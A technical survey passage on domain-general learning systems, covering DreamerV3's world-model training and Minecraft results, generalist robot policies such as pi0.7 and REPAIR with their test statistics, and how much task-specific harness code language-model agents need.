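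Engineers often tune settings by hand. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) used hand-tuned settings for two simulated tasks. The learning rate was mostly 0.0005 for a racing car and 0.0003 for a two-legged walker.

### Learning from predicted outcomes

DreamerV3 trains three neural networks together. The world model predicts what each action will lead to, the critic estimates the return from each situation, and the actor is the policy. Training repeats four steps:

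1. The actor controls the robot or game for a while, and the algorithm stores the observations, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on stretches of this stored experience. It compresses each image into a short code, and learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also learns to redraw the image from the code, so the code has to retain what was visible.
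3. Starting from stored situations, the actor and the world model generate about 15 further steps without using the real environment.
4. The critic estimates the return beyond the last of these steps, and the actor shifts towards the actions with the best predicted results.

Most of the actor's practice therefore takes place inside the world model, so it needs less experience in the actual environment. AERA's models also predict the effects of actions, but they are small rules that people can read, while DreamerV3's default version has about 200 million learned numbers.

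### The devices that replace tuning

The first device compresses large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

This transformation turns 1 into about 0.69, 1,000 into about 6.91, and −1,000 into about −6.91. Numbers close to zero barely change. Atari high scores of 10 and 89,000,000 become about 2.4 and 18.3, a range that one network can handle with the same settings.

DreamerV3 applies symlog directly to sensor readings. For rewards and returns, it uses the same scale to space a row of bins, which are close together near zero and far apart at large values. The network predicts a probability for each bin, and its estimate is the average of the bin values weighted by those probabilities. During training, DreamerV3 splits each true value between the two nearest bins. If these were at 3 and 7, a return of 4 would put 75% on the 3 and 25% on the 7, because 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4. The network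 learns only these percentages, so the size of its corrections doesn't depend on whether a game's rewards are in the ones or the thousands.

The second device rescales returns before the actor learns from them:

signal = (R − v) / max(1, S)

R is the predicted return after an action, v is the critic's estimate of the return, and S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. If those percentiles are 200 and 1,200, S is 1,000, and an action with R 100 above v gives a signal of 0.1. In a game with rewards a thousandth the size, the percentiles are 0.2 and 1.2, and an action with R 0.1 above v also gives a signal of 0.1. Using percentiles instead of the lowest and highest returns prevents a few lucky episodes from shrinking all the other signals.

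The floor of 1 matters when rewards are rare. Before the system has found any reward, the predicted returns are all close to zero and differ mainly because of the critic's errors. If S were 0.0001, dividing by it would inflate these meaningless differences to about 1. The bonus for randomness has a fixed weight of 0.0003, so with 25 possible actions it adds at most 0.0003 × ln 25, or about 0.001. The errors would far outweigh the bonus, and the actor might stop exploring before it found any reward. With the floor, the differences stay at about 0.0001, so the bonus has more influence than the errors. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the first report on DreamerV3, call this simple change the key to using one bonus for both frequent and rare rewards.

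A third technique controls how much detail the world model keeps. Earlier versions needed a different setting for each kind of image. 3D scenes contain a lot of irrelevant detail, so the model should encode them simply, but in some 2D games a few pixels may decide the outcome. DreamerV3 gives only a small weight to making the encodings easy to predict, and removes this objective once the prediction is good enough. Training then focuses on reconstructing the image and predicting the reward.

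### Testing the devices separately

Hafner and colleagues removed the devices one at a time on 14 tasks and found that all of them helped on average. Balancing the world model mattered most, followed by scaling the returns and then the bins. Each device was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others, as one would expect if each replaces a setting that people would otherwise adjust for those tasks.

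Sullivan and colleagues tried five of the devices in PPO, a popular algorithm without a world model. On Atari, researchers usually limit every reward to a size of 1, so a reward of 1,000 counts no more than a reward of 1. With this limit, the devices made little difference to PPO's performance. Removing the limit made PPO perform worse, and the devices recovered most of the loss. On simulated control tasks, where returns already lay between 0 and 1,000, the devices made PPO slightly worse.

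The devices therefore seem to make an algorithm robust to the scale of rewards without improving learning in general. They also needed tuning in their new setting, where Sullivan and colleagues had to change how quickly the return scale adapts and chose different values for Atari and the control tasks.

### Results across domains

Hafner and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with methods that other researchers had designed or tuned for particular benchmarks. The table summarises the 2025 results, except those for Minecraft.

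| Benchmark | Tasks | Experience per task | DreamerV3 against specialised methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 57 | 200 million frames | Ahead of MuZero and Rainbow |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 | 50 million frames | Ahead of PPG and Rainbow |
| DMLab, 3D environments | 30 | 100 million frames | Ahead of IMPALA and R2D2+, which had ten times the data |
| Atari with about two hours of play | 26 | 400,000 frames | Behind EfficientZero, ahead of the rest |
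| Simulated robots, body sensors | 20 | 1 million steps | Level with DMPO and TD-MPC2 |
| The same robots, camera images | 20 | 1 million steps | Ahead of DrQ-v2 and TD-MPC2 |
| BSuite, small diagnostic tests | 23 | Varies | Ahead of Boot DQN |

DreamerV3 also beat PPO on every benchmark, although the team had chosen PPO's settings to work well across domains. This is strong evidence that one learning algorithm can compete with specialized ones.

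DreamerV3 did poorly in some games, which its average scores don't show. The 2024 revision of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* lists the Atari scores by game. DreamerV3 scored 10,977 in Alien, compared with 56,835 for MuZero. It scored 0 in Pitfall, where a human player scores 6,464, and in Skiing it did much worse than random play.

Even with "a single configuration", the 2024 version varied the amount of training per step of experience 32-fold between benchmarks, and used a network with 12 million learned parameters instead of 200 million for the control tasks. Hafner and colleagues made these choices to fit each benchmark's budget of experience and computing time, and found that the smaller network did just as well on the control tasks. A user still has to make such choices, though this is much less work than searching for settings that make learning succeed. *Next Embedding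 Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026), which builds on DreamerV3, also sets the amount of training separately for each benchmark.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3's best-known result is from the video game Minecraft, where every episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone with it, make a better pickaxe, and so on through 12 items. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Earlier systems needed recordings of human play or a carefully ordered series of lessons.

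In the 2023 report, the team trained DreamerV3 in 40 runs of 100 million steps each. Of these runs, 24 found at least one diamond, in only 50 episodes altogether. The first diamond came after 29 million steps. By 2024, an improved version found a diamond in all ten of its training runs, though at the end of training it succeeded in 0.4% of episodes. It scored 9.1 points on average, with one point for each of the 12 items. The next best algorithm, which the team had tuned for Minecraft, scored 7.1.

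The project page for *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* gives 30 million steps as 17 days of play. At that rate, a full run of 100 million steps is about 58 days of play, although the paper gives about 100 days. Training took nine days on one graphics processor. DreamerV3 can discover a long sequence of skills without demonstrations, but it needs far more practice than a person and remains unreliable.

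### What people made for each task

DreamerV3 reduces one kind of task-specific engineering, the search for settings. People still have to define the task, which can take a lot of work, as it did for Minecraft.

The reward was one point for each of the 12 items on the way to the diamond. This list contains knowledge about how to play. DreamerV3 discounts future rewards by 0.3% per step, so a diamond 20 minutes (24,000 steps) away would count for only 0.997^24,000, or about 10^−31, of its value. The system could hardly have learned to gather wood for the diamond alone. Each item also earns its point only once per episode. If every log earned a point, chopping trees for half an hour could earn more reward than looking for a diamond.

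The team also worked on the interface, reducing the game's complicated controls to 25 actions, including ready-made ones for crafting. The jump action also moves the player forward, because jumping on the spot would be of little use. The system receives a small image, the player's health and hunger, and a count of every item the player holds.

Breaking a block of wood normally requires holding down a button for about 400 steps. A policy choosing randomly among 25 actions would do this with a probability of about 1 in 10^559, so the team followed earlier researchers and made blocks break faster. They also fixed a rule in the original environment that ended an episode when the player broke the diamond ore, often before the player had picked up the diamond and received the reward. They found this problem by playing the game themselves.

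Most importantly, somebody had already built a simulator in which DreamerV3 could fail and restart millions of times. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that real environments may offer neither easy restarts nor accurate simulators. Zhu also calls reward design an important engineering problem in itself, since a robot's reward may have to combine success, speed, energy use and safety. Language models can do part of the reward design. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o writes the function that measures progress on a task, but someone still has to decide whether that function measures the right thing.

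Each task also needs its own training run. DreamerV3 can learn to find diamonds, play Pong or control a robot, but each policy it produces can do only the task it was trained on.

### Work since DreamerV3

Later researchers have mostly kept DreamerV3's fixed settings and changed how the world model learns. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) removes the step of redrawing images, because redrawing makes the model learn background detail and can make it neglect small but important objects. Other methods without this step usually train on altered images, but the right alteration depends on the task. For example, changing the colours does harm if colour matters. R2-Dreamer doesn't need altered images, performs about as well as DreamerV3 on standard tests, and trains 1.59 times faster. It still learned each of 50 robot-arm tasks separately.

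*Flying on Imagination* (2026) applies a similar world model to drone navigation. Its researchers first compared several configurations, then found that the best one worked in all four of their environments without retuning. Researchers still commonly train a new model for each environment. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), for example, trained DreamerV3 and two other kinds of world model four times for every environment.

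The largest change came with Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), which learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play without interacting with the game. Training this way is an advantage for robots, since a half-trained policy can do damage. Dreamer 4 keeps DreamerV3's bins but no longer needs to scale returns, because its actor learns only from whether an action did better or worse than expected. One network learned 20 Minecraft tasks, a step towards training a single policy for many tasks.

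Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes. This rate isn't directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because the episodes were twice as long and the system had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Dreamer 4 also relied on more human work: the recordings, labels for the events in them, and a hand-written sequence of tasks leading to the diamond.

### What anyone can guarantee about a trained policy

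Developers can freeze a DreamerV3 policy after training, but it still samples its actions from the probabilities it learned. DreamerV3 always spreads one percent of the probability evenly over all the actions, so each of the 25 actions in Minecraft has at least a 1 in 2,500 chance at every step. At 20 steps per second, even an action to which the network gives almost no probability will occur about once every two minutes. This rarely matters in a game, but it could if the action made a robot drop something. Always taking the most likely action would make the policy repeatable, but the policy would then differ slightly from the one Hafner and colleagues tested.

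Proving much about the policy's behaviour would be very hard, as it is for image classifiers, because each Minecraft image contains 12,288 numbers. Confidence in the policy has to come from test episodes, which provide an estimate of how often it succeeds in worlds like those tested.

Such an estimate applies only to one trained policy. Training uses random numbers, for example to set a network's initial weights, and their starting value is called the seed (unrelated to AERA's seed). *GzDRL* (2026) reports training a policy to hover in a simulator. Five runs with the same seed gave identical networks, each with a return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or 7% of the mean. Training was repeatable with a given seed, but nobody could have predicted the result for a new seed without running it.

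The differences can be much larger. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), policies that differed only in their seed reached between 26% and 67% of their goals. Their training scores did little to predict these differences. Two runs that scored 0.39 and 0.40 in training reached 67% and 43% of their goals, respectively.

Results also varied between runs in DreamerV3's first Minecraft experiment. Of the 40 runs, 16 never found a diamond, while the best run found one in six separate episodes. Chance can explain some of this variation. The runs had 50 successes in total, and if all 40 had been equally good, chance alone would have left about 11 with none.

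Similar differences appear on real machines. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes a robot arm trained to imitate people, which is not reinforcement learning but also depends on a seed. With one method, four seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, mainly because some policies often failed to start moving. With another method, the seeds differed no more than chance would explain. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that studies often overlook variation between runs, and that it matters most when a system learns in the real world, where a bad run has real consequences.

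Developers can train several policies and keep the one with the best test score, but that score will probably overstate how well the policy performs. If four policies each succeed half the time and get ten attempts, the highest score will average between six and seven successes. The developers therefore need to test the chosen policy again on new attempts.

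## One trained policy for many robot tasks

DreamerV3 produces a separate policy for every task it learns. Robot makers would prefer a single trained policy that can already do many tasks and needs only an instruction to do another, which is the most ambitious grade of domain independence. Most recent attempts use vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text, mostly from the internet, and then train it on recordings of robots at work, usually with a person steering. From the images and text, the network learns what a spoon looks like and what people use it for, which would be very expensive to teach with robots alone.

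### From an instruction to a movement

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence with about 5 billion learned numbers. About 4 billion belong to a vision-language model that started as Google's Gemma 3. Another 860 million form the "action expert", which produces the movements. The policy repeats three steps:

1. It takes in up to four camera images with a few earlier frames from each, the robot's joint positions, the task ("clean the kitchen") and the current step ("open the fridge door"). A second network usually chooses the step, but a person can do it instead.
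2. The action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a sequence of 50 commands, which is one second of movement on most of the robots.
3. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the policy computes a new sequence from fresh images.

Because of the random numbers, the same images can lead to slightly different movements unless developers fix those numbers.

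Developers often discard poor recordings because a network trained to imitate them also learns their mistakes. Ai and colleagues kept them and labelled each one with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot had made a mistake. When they run the policy, they always request quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings improved the policy when it was trained with these labels, but could make it worse when it wasn't. People had to supply the scores and mark the mistakes, so the method replaces some of the work of selecting data with labelling.

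### Robots with different bodies

A network has a fixed number of outputs, but robots differ in how many numbers they need per command. An arm with six joints and a gripper needs seven, while a humanoid with two hands needs many more. Some designers give each robot its own output layer. Others use one long list of outputs in which every kind of joint has a reserved place.

Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, tried a simpler design that gives every robot 32 outputs and fills the unused ones with zeros, so the arm that uses seven numbers has 25 zeros. They trained one policy on several simulated benchmarks together and compared the three designs. The table gives success rates in percent.

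| Simulated benchmark | Reserved places | Separate output layers | Padding with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, one arm | 97.2 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 63.9 | 60.6 | 65.2 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 71.4 | 67.8 | 74.3 |
| RoboTwin, two arms, varied scenes | 86.6 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| RoboCasa, humanoid | 52.3 | 53.5 | 57.3 |

Padding did slightly better on all of them, so this piece of robot-specific engineering seems unnecessary. However, the training data included demonstrations from every robot tested, and transferring a skill to a robot that has never performed it is harder.

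Ai and colleagues tested whether a policy could fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms without any folding data from those arms. Most of their folding data came from shorter, much lighter arms. The policy succeeded 80% of the time on the UR5e arms. Ten experienced human operators, who also knew the task only from other robots, succeeded on 80.6% of their first attempts. The policy gripped the cloth from directly above instead of at an angle, which suited the larger arms better. The result is impressive, but the policy had data from the UR5e arms doing other tasks, and the operators would presumably have improved with practice.

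A completely new robot still needs its own data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* reports that this version of the model, which runs on the robot itself, adapts to a new body with fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training.

### Generalists against specialists

Ye and colleagues trained the same network on each benchmark separately and then on all of them together, and found little sign that the generalist policy was worse than the specialists. The generalist scored 57.3% on the humanoid benchmark, against 53.8% for the specialist, and 74.3% on the Google robot, against 76.0%. On LIBERO they report 97.8% for the generalist and 98.8% for the specialist, but the specialist's four scores average only 97.9%, so the two are probably level.

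Both kinds of policy depended heavily on demonstrations of the tasks themselves. On the 24 humanoid tasks, the specialist succeeded 9.8% of the time with 10 demonstrations per task, 39.4% with 100 and 53.8% with 1,000. When Ye and colleagues pretrained the network on about 230,000 recordings from a wide mixture of robots, its final success rate fell from 53.8% to 27.8%.

Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. The labels on their recordings may explain why this result differs from the other study's, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

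Success rates on real robots can be much lower than in simulation. Ye and colleagues entered their generalist policy in RoboChallenge, a public set of tests on physical robots. Across 11 tasks it succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.7% for π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. The generalist put a cup on a coaster every time but never folded a dishcloth or wiped the table. The per-task rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests ten attempts per task.

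π0.7 does better on tasks that its developers have worked on for longer. Ai and colleagues compared it with specialists that had each practised one task through reinforcement learning, such as making espresso, folding laundry or building boxes. The single policy had similar success rates, and it folded more varied laundry and built more boxes per hour. However, its training data included recordings of the specialists at work. A version without any recordings of robots acting on their own did significantly worse. Much of the task-specific engineering had therefore gone into the specialists, and the generalist inherited the result.

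Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones. They admit that it is hard to tell which tasks are really unfamiliar, because such a large collection of recordings may contain similar tasks.

The success rates of Google DeepMind's models vary with the task and the robot's hand. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives DeepMind's results for its July 2026 model. With a simple gripper, the model succeeded in 89.6% of precision insertions. With a five-fingered hand, a humanoid unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It picked objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%.

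*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model in November. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, the company tested it on more than 200 tasks and found success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's. Humanoid robots using it assembled car components at several Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. With that success rate, a robot attempting one assembly a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult, and Carolina Parada, who leads its robotics work, says developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in specific situations and a broad range of tasks.

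### Where specialists return

Many failures occur in short phases that need precision. A policy may bring a peg to within a few millimetres of its socket and then fail to insert it. In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this with two robot arms that had to pick up a peg and a socket and join them. They trained π0.5 on 50, 100, 200 and 300 human demonstrations, and it failed all 30 test attempts each time.

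One existing remedy lets a small specialist network take over for the difficult phase. The specialist learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the phase succeeds. This worked in all 30 attempts, but the movements were jerky, and each difficult phase needs its own specialist. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried to transfer the skill to the VLA and remove the specialist. Simply training the VLA on ten recordings of the specialist produced only 18 successes in 30 attempts. The VLA copied the jerky movements, and when it strayed from the recorded movements, it had few examples of how to recover.

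Their method, REPAIR, gives the VLA more to learn from. At each moment of a difficult phase, the specialist proposes eight short sequences of actions, and a critic estimates how well each will turn out. The VLA learns from all eight, with weights

w_i = exp(A_i / 0.1) / Σ_j exp(A_j / 0.1)

where A_i is the number of standard deviations by which proposal i scores above the average of the eight. A proposal that scores 0.2 standard deviations higher than another therefore counts e², or about seven times, as much. This raised the success rate to 90%.

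The VLA then made ten attempts by itself. The specialist proposed better actions for the situations that arose but never took control, so the VLA learned to correct its own errors. After this stage, it succeeded every time. On a table-clearing task, training on ten recordings of the specialist and ten of the VLA's own attempts gave 100% success, compared with 90% for training on 50 recordings of the specialist alone.

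The table shows the number of successes in 30 attempts on all six tasks. The "human corrections" column is for a method in which people take over when the robot goes wrong and the policy learns from what they do.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Specialist takes over | Human corrections | REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a stick on a plate | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Insert a peg with one arm | 10 | 30 | 18 | 30 |
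| Join a peg and socket with two arms | 0 | 30 | 19 | 30 |
| Pack a grocery bag | 4 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Move two bowls to a basket | 6 | 30 | 19 | 30 |
| Put toys in a drawer and close it | 0 | 30 | 24 | 30 |

This is strong evidence that a general policy can learn a specialist's skill. The difference from human corrections is too large to be luck on most of the longer tasks, though not on the grocery bag. If two equally good methods together fail three times in 60 attempts, all three failures will come from one particular method about one time in eight by chance.

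REPAIR still requires specialists during training, and people have to mark the difficult phases. Jiang and colleagues show that the repaired policy needs no helpers during a task, but they report no test of whether it can still do other tasks.

Other researchers use the generalist to produce a specialist and then discard the generalist. Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *FIERCE*, first train a small network on a generalist's successful attempts, then let it practise one task on a real robot. Another network estimates how much progress the robot has made and how likely it is to fail. The two estimates can conflict. For example, pushing a misaligned connector towards its socket looks like progress but may jam it, so the robot may need to pull back and appear to lose progress to save the attempt.

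After 300 practice attempts per task, the small specialist policy inserted a peg 91% of the time and stacked cups 93% of the time. The generalist π0.5, which Tan and colleagues had adapted to the same tasks, succeeded 78% and 82% of the time. The specialist's 95th-percentile response time was about 22 milliseconds, compared with 94 for the generalist. The speed advantage is easy to believe because the specialist's network is small. The gap in success is less certain, because Tan and colleagues trained each policy only once and don't fully document the number of test attempts. The generalist had also learned only from successful examples, without the reinforcement learning that the specialist received, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialising.

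### Practice on many tasks

Practising each task separately takes many attempts, so a general policy would be more useful if practice on some tasks improved its performance on others. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*. They had π0.5 practise picking up household objects, varying the number of tasks from 1 to 144. Each task combined an object with a room, and π0.5 made 200 attempts at each, or 28,800 in the largest experiment. They then tested it on familiar objects in new rooms and on six new objects.

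They compared three ways of learning from the attempts. The simplest trains the policy to imitate its own successes. Another leaves the policy unchanged and trains a critic to pick the best of 32 actions the policy proposes. The most effective method on average also uses a critic, but trains the policy to produce actions that the critic scores highly.

After practice on a single task, the policy often became worse at picking up new objects. After practice on many tasks, the methods that used a critic got better at tasks they had never practised, by up to 58 percentage points in new rooms and 39 with new objects. Practising with more kinds of objects helped with both new objects and new rooms, but practising with one object in more rooms hardly helped with new objects. This makes sense because a new object may need a different grip, whereas a new room mostly changes what the cameras see.

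After 144 tasks, the method that was best overall picked up wine bottles in only 12% of attempts, well below the rate before any practice. Leaving the policy unchanged and using the critic to choose actions gave a 44% success rate. A developer who looked only at the average would have installed the update without noticing the decline. Improvement also failed to carry over on LIBERO, where the tasks differ more from each other.

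Specialists were still slightly better at the tasks they were trained on. Training on 16 tasks together took about a third as much computation as 16 separate training runs for a similar improvement, so the generalist's main advantages were lower computation and its performance on new tasks.

### Cameras, tables and starting positions

A task can become unfamiliar even when the instruction stays the same. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* with 2,331 attempts on a real robot arm. They trained π0, a predecessor of π0.5, on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a block inside. They then varied the object's position over a grid of 121 points, the table height and the camera position, and tested every combination the arm could reach.

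Moving an object about six inches, to a part of the table not covered by the demonstrations, hurt performance most. Moving the camera about two and a half feet, to a new position between two familiar ones, hurt slightly less, and changing the table height by an inch hurt least. This ranking depends on the size of each change. When several things changed together, their effects roughly added up.

Some differences in the policy's performance were hard to anticipate. It did much worse at the lowest table height than at the highest, although it had learned from the same number of demonstrations at each. More demonstrations made it worse at some positions. But Liao and colleagues found that the policy behaved consistently when they repeated a test with the same arrangement.

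Robot policies are also substantially sensitive to the robot's starting position and the camera's viewpoint, according to benchmarks cited in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies policies that predict a short video of what will happen as well as choosing actions. In simulation, letting the actions depend on the predicted video raised success under unfamiliar conditions by about 15 percentage points, but lowered it by 2 to 4 points on a separate set of familiar tasks. These policies tend to cope better with changes in lighting or image noise, but remain vulnerable to changes in geometry, such as a moved camera.

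### What each deployment still needs

The network's design can stay the same across tasks, but people still have to supply data and judge the results. The table lists this work for four of these projects.

| Project | Data for the new task or robot | Practice on the robot | Other human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPAIR | 50 to 100 demonstrations per task | 50 attempts per task | Marking difficult phases, intervening while specialists learn |
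| FIERCE | Successful attempts by a generalist, or demonstrations | 300 attempts per task | Checking whether each attempt succeeded |
| On-Device 2 | Fewer than 200 examples per new robot | Not stated | A few hours of training |
| π0.7 with coaching | No new demonstrations | Attempts under spoken or written guidance | Giving instructions step by step |

Coaching requires the least engineering. Ai and colleagues had no robot recordings of anyone loading an air fryer, so a person guided π0.7 with instructions like "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". They then trained a second network to give those instructions, and the robot did the task about as well without the coach. The method works only if the policy can already perform each step.

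Every robot also needs some calibration. Ye and colleagues scale each robot's commands to a standard range and write a thin adapter that puts its images and commands into a common format. The π0.7 robots use an ordinary feedback controller to turn the policy's commands into motion. If someone moves a camera, they may have to move it back or collect new demonstrations for the policy.

Safety limits are separate from the policy too. FIERCE penalises actions that seem likely to fail, but Tan and colleagues say this does not guarantee safety, and they keep independent hardware safeguards. DeepMind tests whether people can persuade a robot to do something dangerous. UA.News reports that DeepMind's system resisted 98.8% of such attempts when it used the company's Gemini 4 Argon model. If that rate applies to all 1,500 prompts in the published test set, about 18 succeeded.

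### What thirty successes support

No one has proved that any of these policies will perform a task correctly, so confidence in them has to come from trials, as it did for DreamerV3.

If a policy succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of 30 successes in a row is p^30. A policy that fails one time in ten would therefore get a perfect score about 4% of the time. Setting p^30 = 0.05 gives p = 0.905, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. REPAIR's perfect score on one task therefore supports a success rate of at least about 90%.

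| Successes without a failure | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% |
| 15 | 81.9% |
| 30 | 90.5% |
| 299 | 99.0% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

REPAIR succeeded in all 180 attempts across its six tasks, which gives a lower bound of 98.3% on the average success rate. The rate on a single task could be lower, since five perfect tasks and one that fails one time in ten would also average 98.3%. Liao and colleagues note that studies usually run fewer than 15 attempts per task, so even a perfect score can't rule out a failure rate of almost one in five.

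Larger tests soon become impractical. Each of Liao and colleagues' attempts took about a minute, including the time to rearrange the objects, so the 2,995 successes in a row needed to support a 99.9% success rate would take about 50 hours. Supporting a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million attempts without a failure, or nearly six years of testing day and night. A single failure raises the number of attempts needed to support a 99% success rate from 299 to 473. Using a statistical model to choose the most informative arrangement to test next can save some of this effort. It typically saved Liao and colleagues 20 to 40 attempts out of 100 when they mapped where a policy does well or badly, but it can't reveal a failure that depends on something nobody varied.

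The bounds also hold only if the robot will face the same mix of situations as in the test. In REPAIR's single-arm task, the peg and socket started in the same arrangement every time, so 30 successes are little evidence of what would happen if someone moved the socket. Developers also need to retest the policy whenever they retrain it, as the wine bottle example showed.

Finally, a success rate counts all failures equally, whether the robot drops a bowl or hits a person. A policy could therefore improve its score by dropping fewer bowls while becoming more likely to hit someone.

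## Language-model agents with and without task-specific control code

Robot policies usually need new recordings for a new task, but a large language model can often start from a written description. Because the model only produces text, it needs a program, called a harness, that supplies it with a description of the situation, carries out the actions it chooses and stores its notes. The model and harness together form an agent. Developers can use one harness for every task or write a special one for each. Whether the special ones are worth the effort is a new form of an old question about how much knowledge of a task people should build into a program.

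### The argument over built-in knowledge

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described the General Problem Solver in 1959. It kept its problem-solving method separate from its knowledge of any particular task. The method, called means-ends analysis, compares the current situation with the goal and looks for an action that reduces the difference. If something prevents the action, removing the obstacle becomes a new goal. In Newell and Simon's example, a parent wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which driving would reduce, but the car won't start without a new battery, so the parent must first get one from a repair shop.

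For every new domain, someone still had to list the objects, the actions and the differences each action reduces. The program was therefore a general engine with a hand-written model, like Remote Agent's planner. It solved puzzles and proved simple theorems, but larger problems required too much search.

Edward Feigenbaum drew the opposite lesson from DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer readings. A fairly small molecule can have millions of possible structures, and DENDRAL used chemists' rules about how molecules break apart to eliminate most of them before searching. In 1977 Feigenbaum argued that a program's power comes mainly from specialist knowledge and only secondarily from its general method of reasoning. He also recognised the weakness of this approach, which was the labour of getting knowledge out of experts and into rules.

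In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Richard Sutton argued that building in human knowledge helps at first, but that general methods that exploit growing computing power, namely search and learning, eventually do better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Rodney Brooks replied within days, in "A Better Lesson", that the human engineering had moved elsewhere. For example, people designed image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the network's structure and assemble its training data.

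Sutton and Brooks can both be right, because Sutton described which methods win over decades and Brooks described where people do the work at any given time. If Sutton's argument applies to agents, a hand-written harness should help less as models improve. Some of the work should move elsewhere if Brooks's argument applies.

### What a harness does

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into six parts. Some of these parts are easier than others to keep the same in every environment.

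| Part | Job | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Observation interface | Presents the situation to the model | The file format, but not the contents |
| Context manager | Selects what the model sees at each step | Nearly everything |
| Control loop | Calls the model, resumes it and stops it | Everything except rules about particular situations |
| Action interface | Carries out the model's choices | The message format, but not the list of actions |
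| State store | Keeps notes, files and partial results | Nearly everything |
| Verification and governance | Checks results and blocks forbidden actions | Only generic checks |

Task-specific rules are often small. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe coding agents that could program but saved their changes incorrectly before submitting them, so the benchmark received an empty patch. The harness had no check for this error, and adding one before submission raised an agent's pass rate by more than 2%.

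### One agent in three environments

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested how far an agent can get without such additions. The agent used OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which can read files, write programs and run them. The rest of the harness was a short control script and a small program for sending actions and saving observations. A run worked as follows:

1. The script started the environment and told Codex to read a file describing it and achieve the goal stated there.
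2. Codex studied the observations, wrote its own tools if it wanted to, and sent actions, often many of them before it stopped.
3. When Codex stopped, the script checked whether the environment had ended. If it hadn't, the script resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal.

Rodionov used this agent unchanged in three very different environments. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of visual puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. In AGI Maze, the player looks for a treasure and an exit in a labyrinth with hidden walls. Terminal-Bench consists of practical tasks on the command line.

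The experiment compared two versions of one instruction. The baseline told Codex to continue until it had completed the task. The other, Stop-and-report, told it to continue only while it could proceed confidently, and otherwise to stop and report the problem. Nobody answered these reports. The script sent its usual reminder, with a suggestion to reread the description if necessary.

Rodionov also ran two agents with control code for ARC-AGI-3, which the next part explains. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games and, in brackets, the number of weighted tokens used, in millions. The score is a percentage based on how many levels the agent completed and how few actions it used compared with people. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes. A written token counts as 1, a newly read one as 1/6 and one read again from a cache as 1/60.

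| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted resets | Built for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
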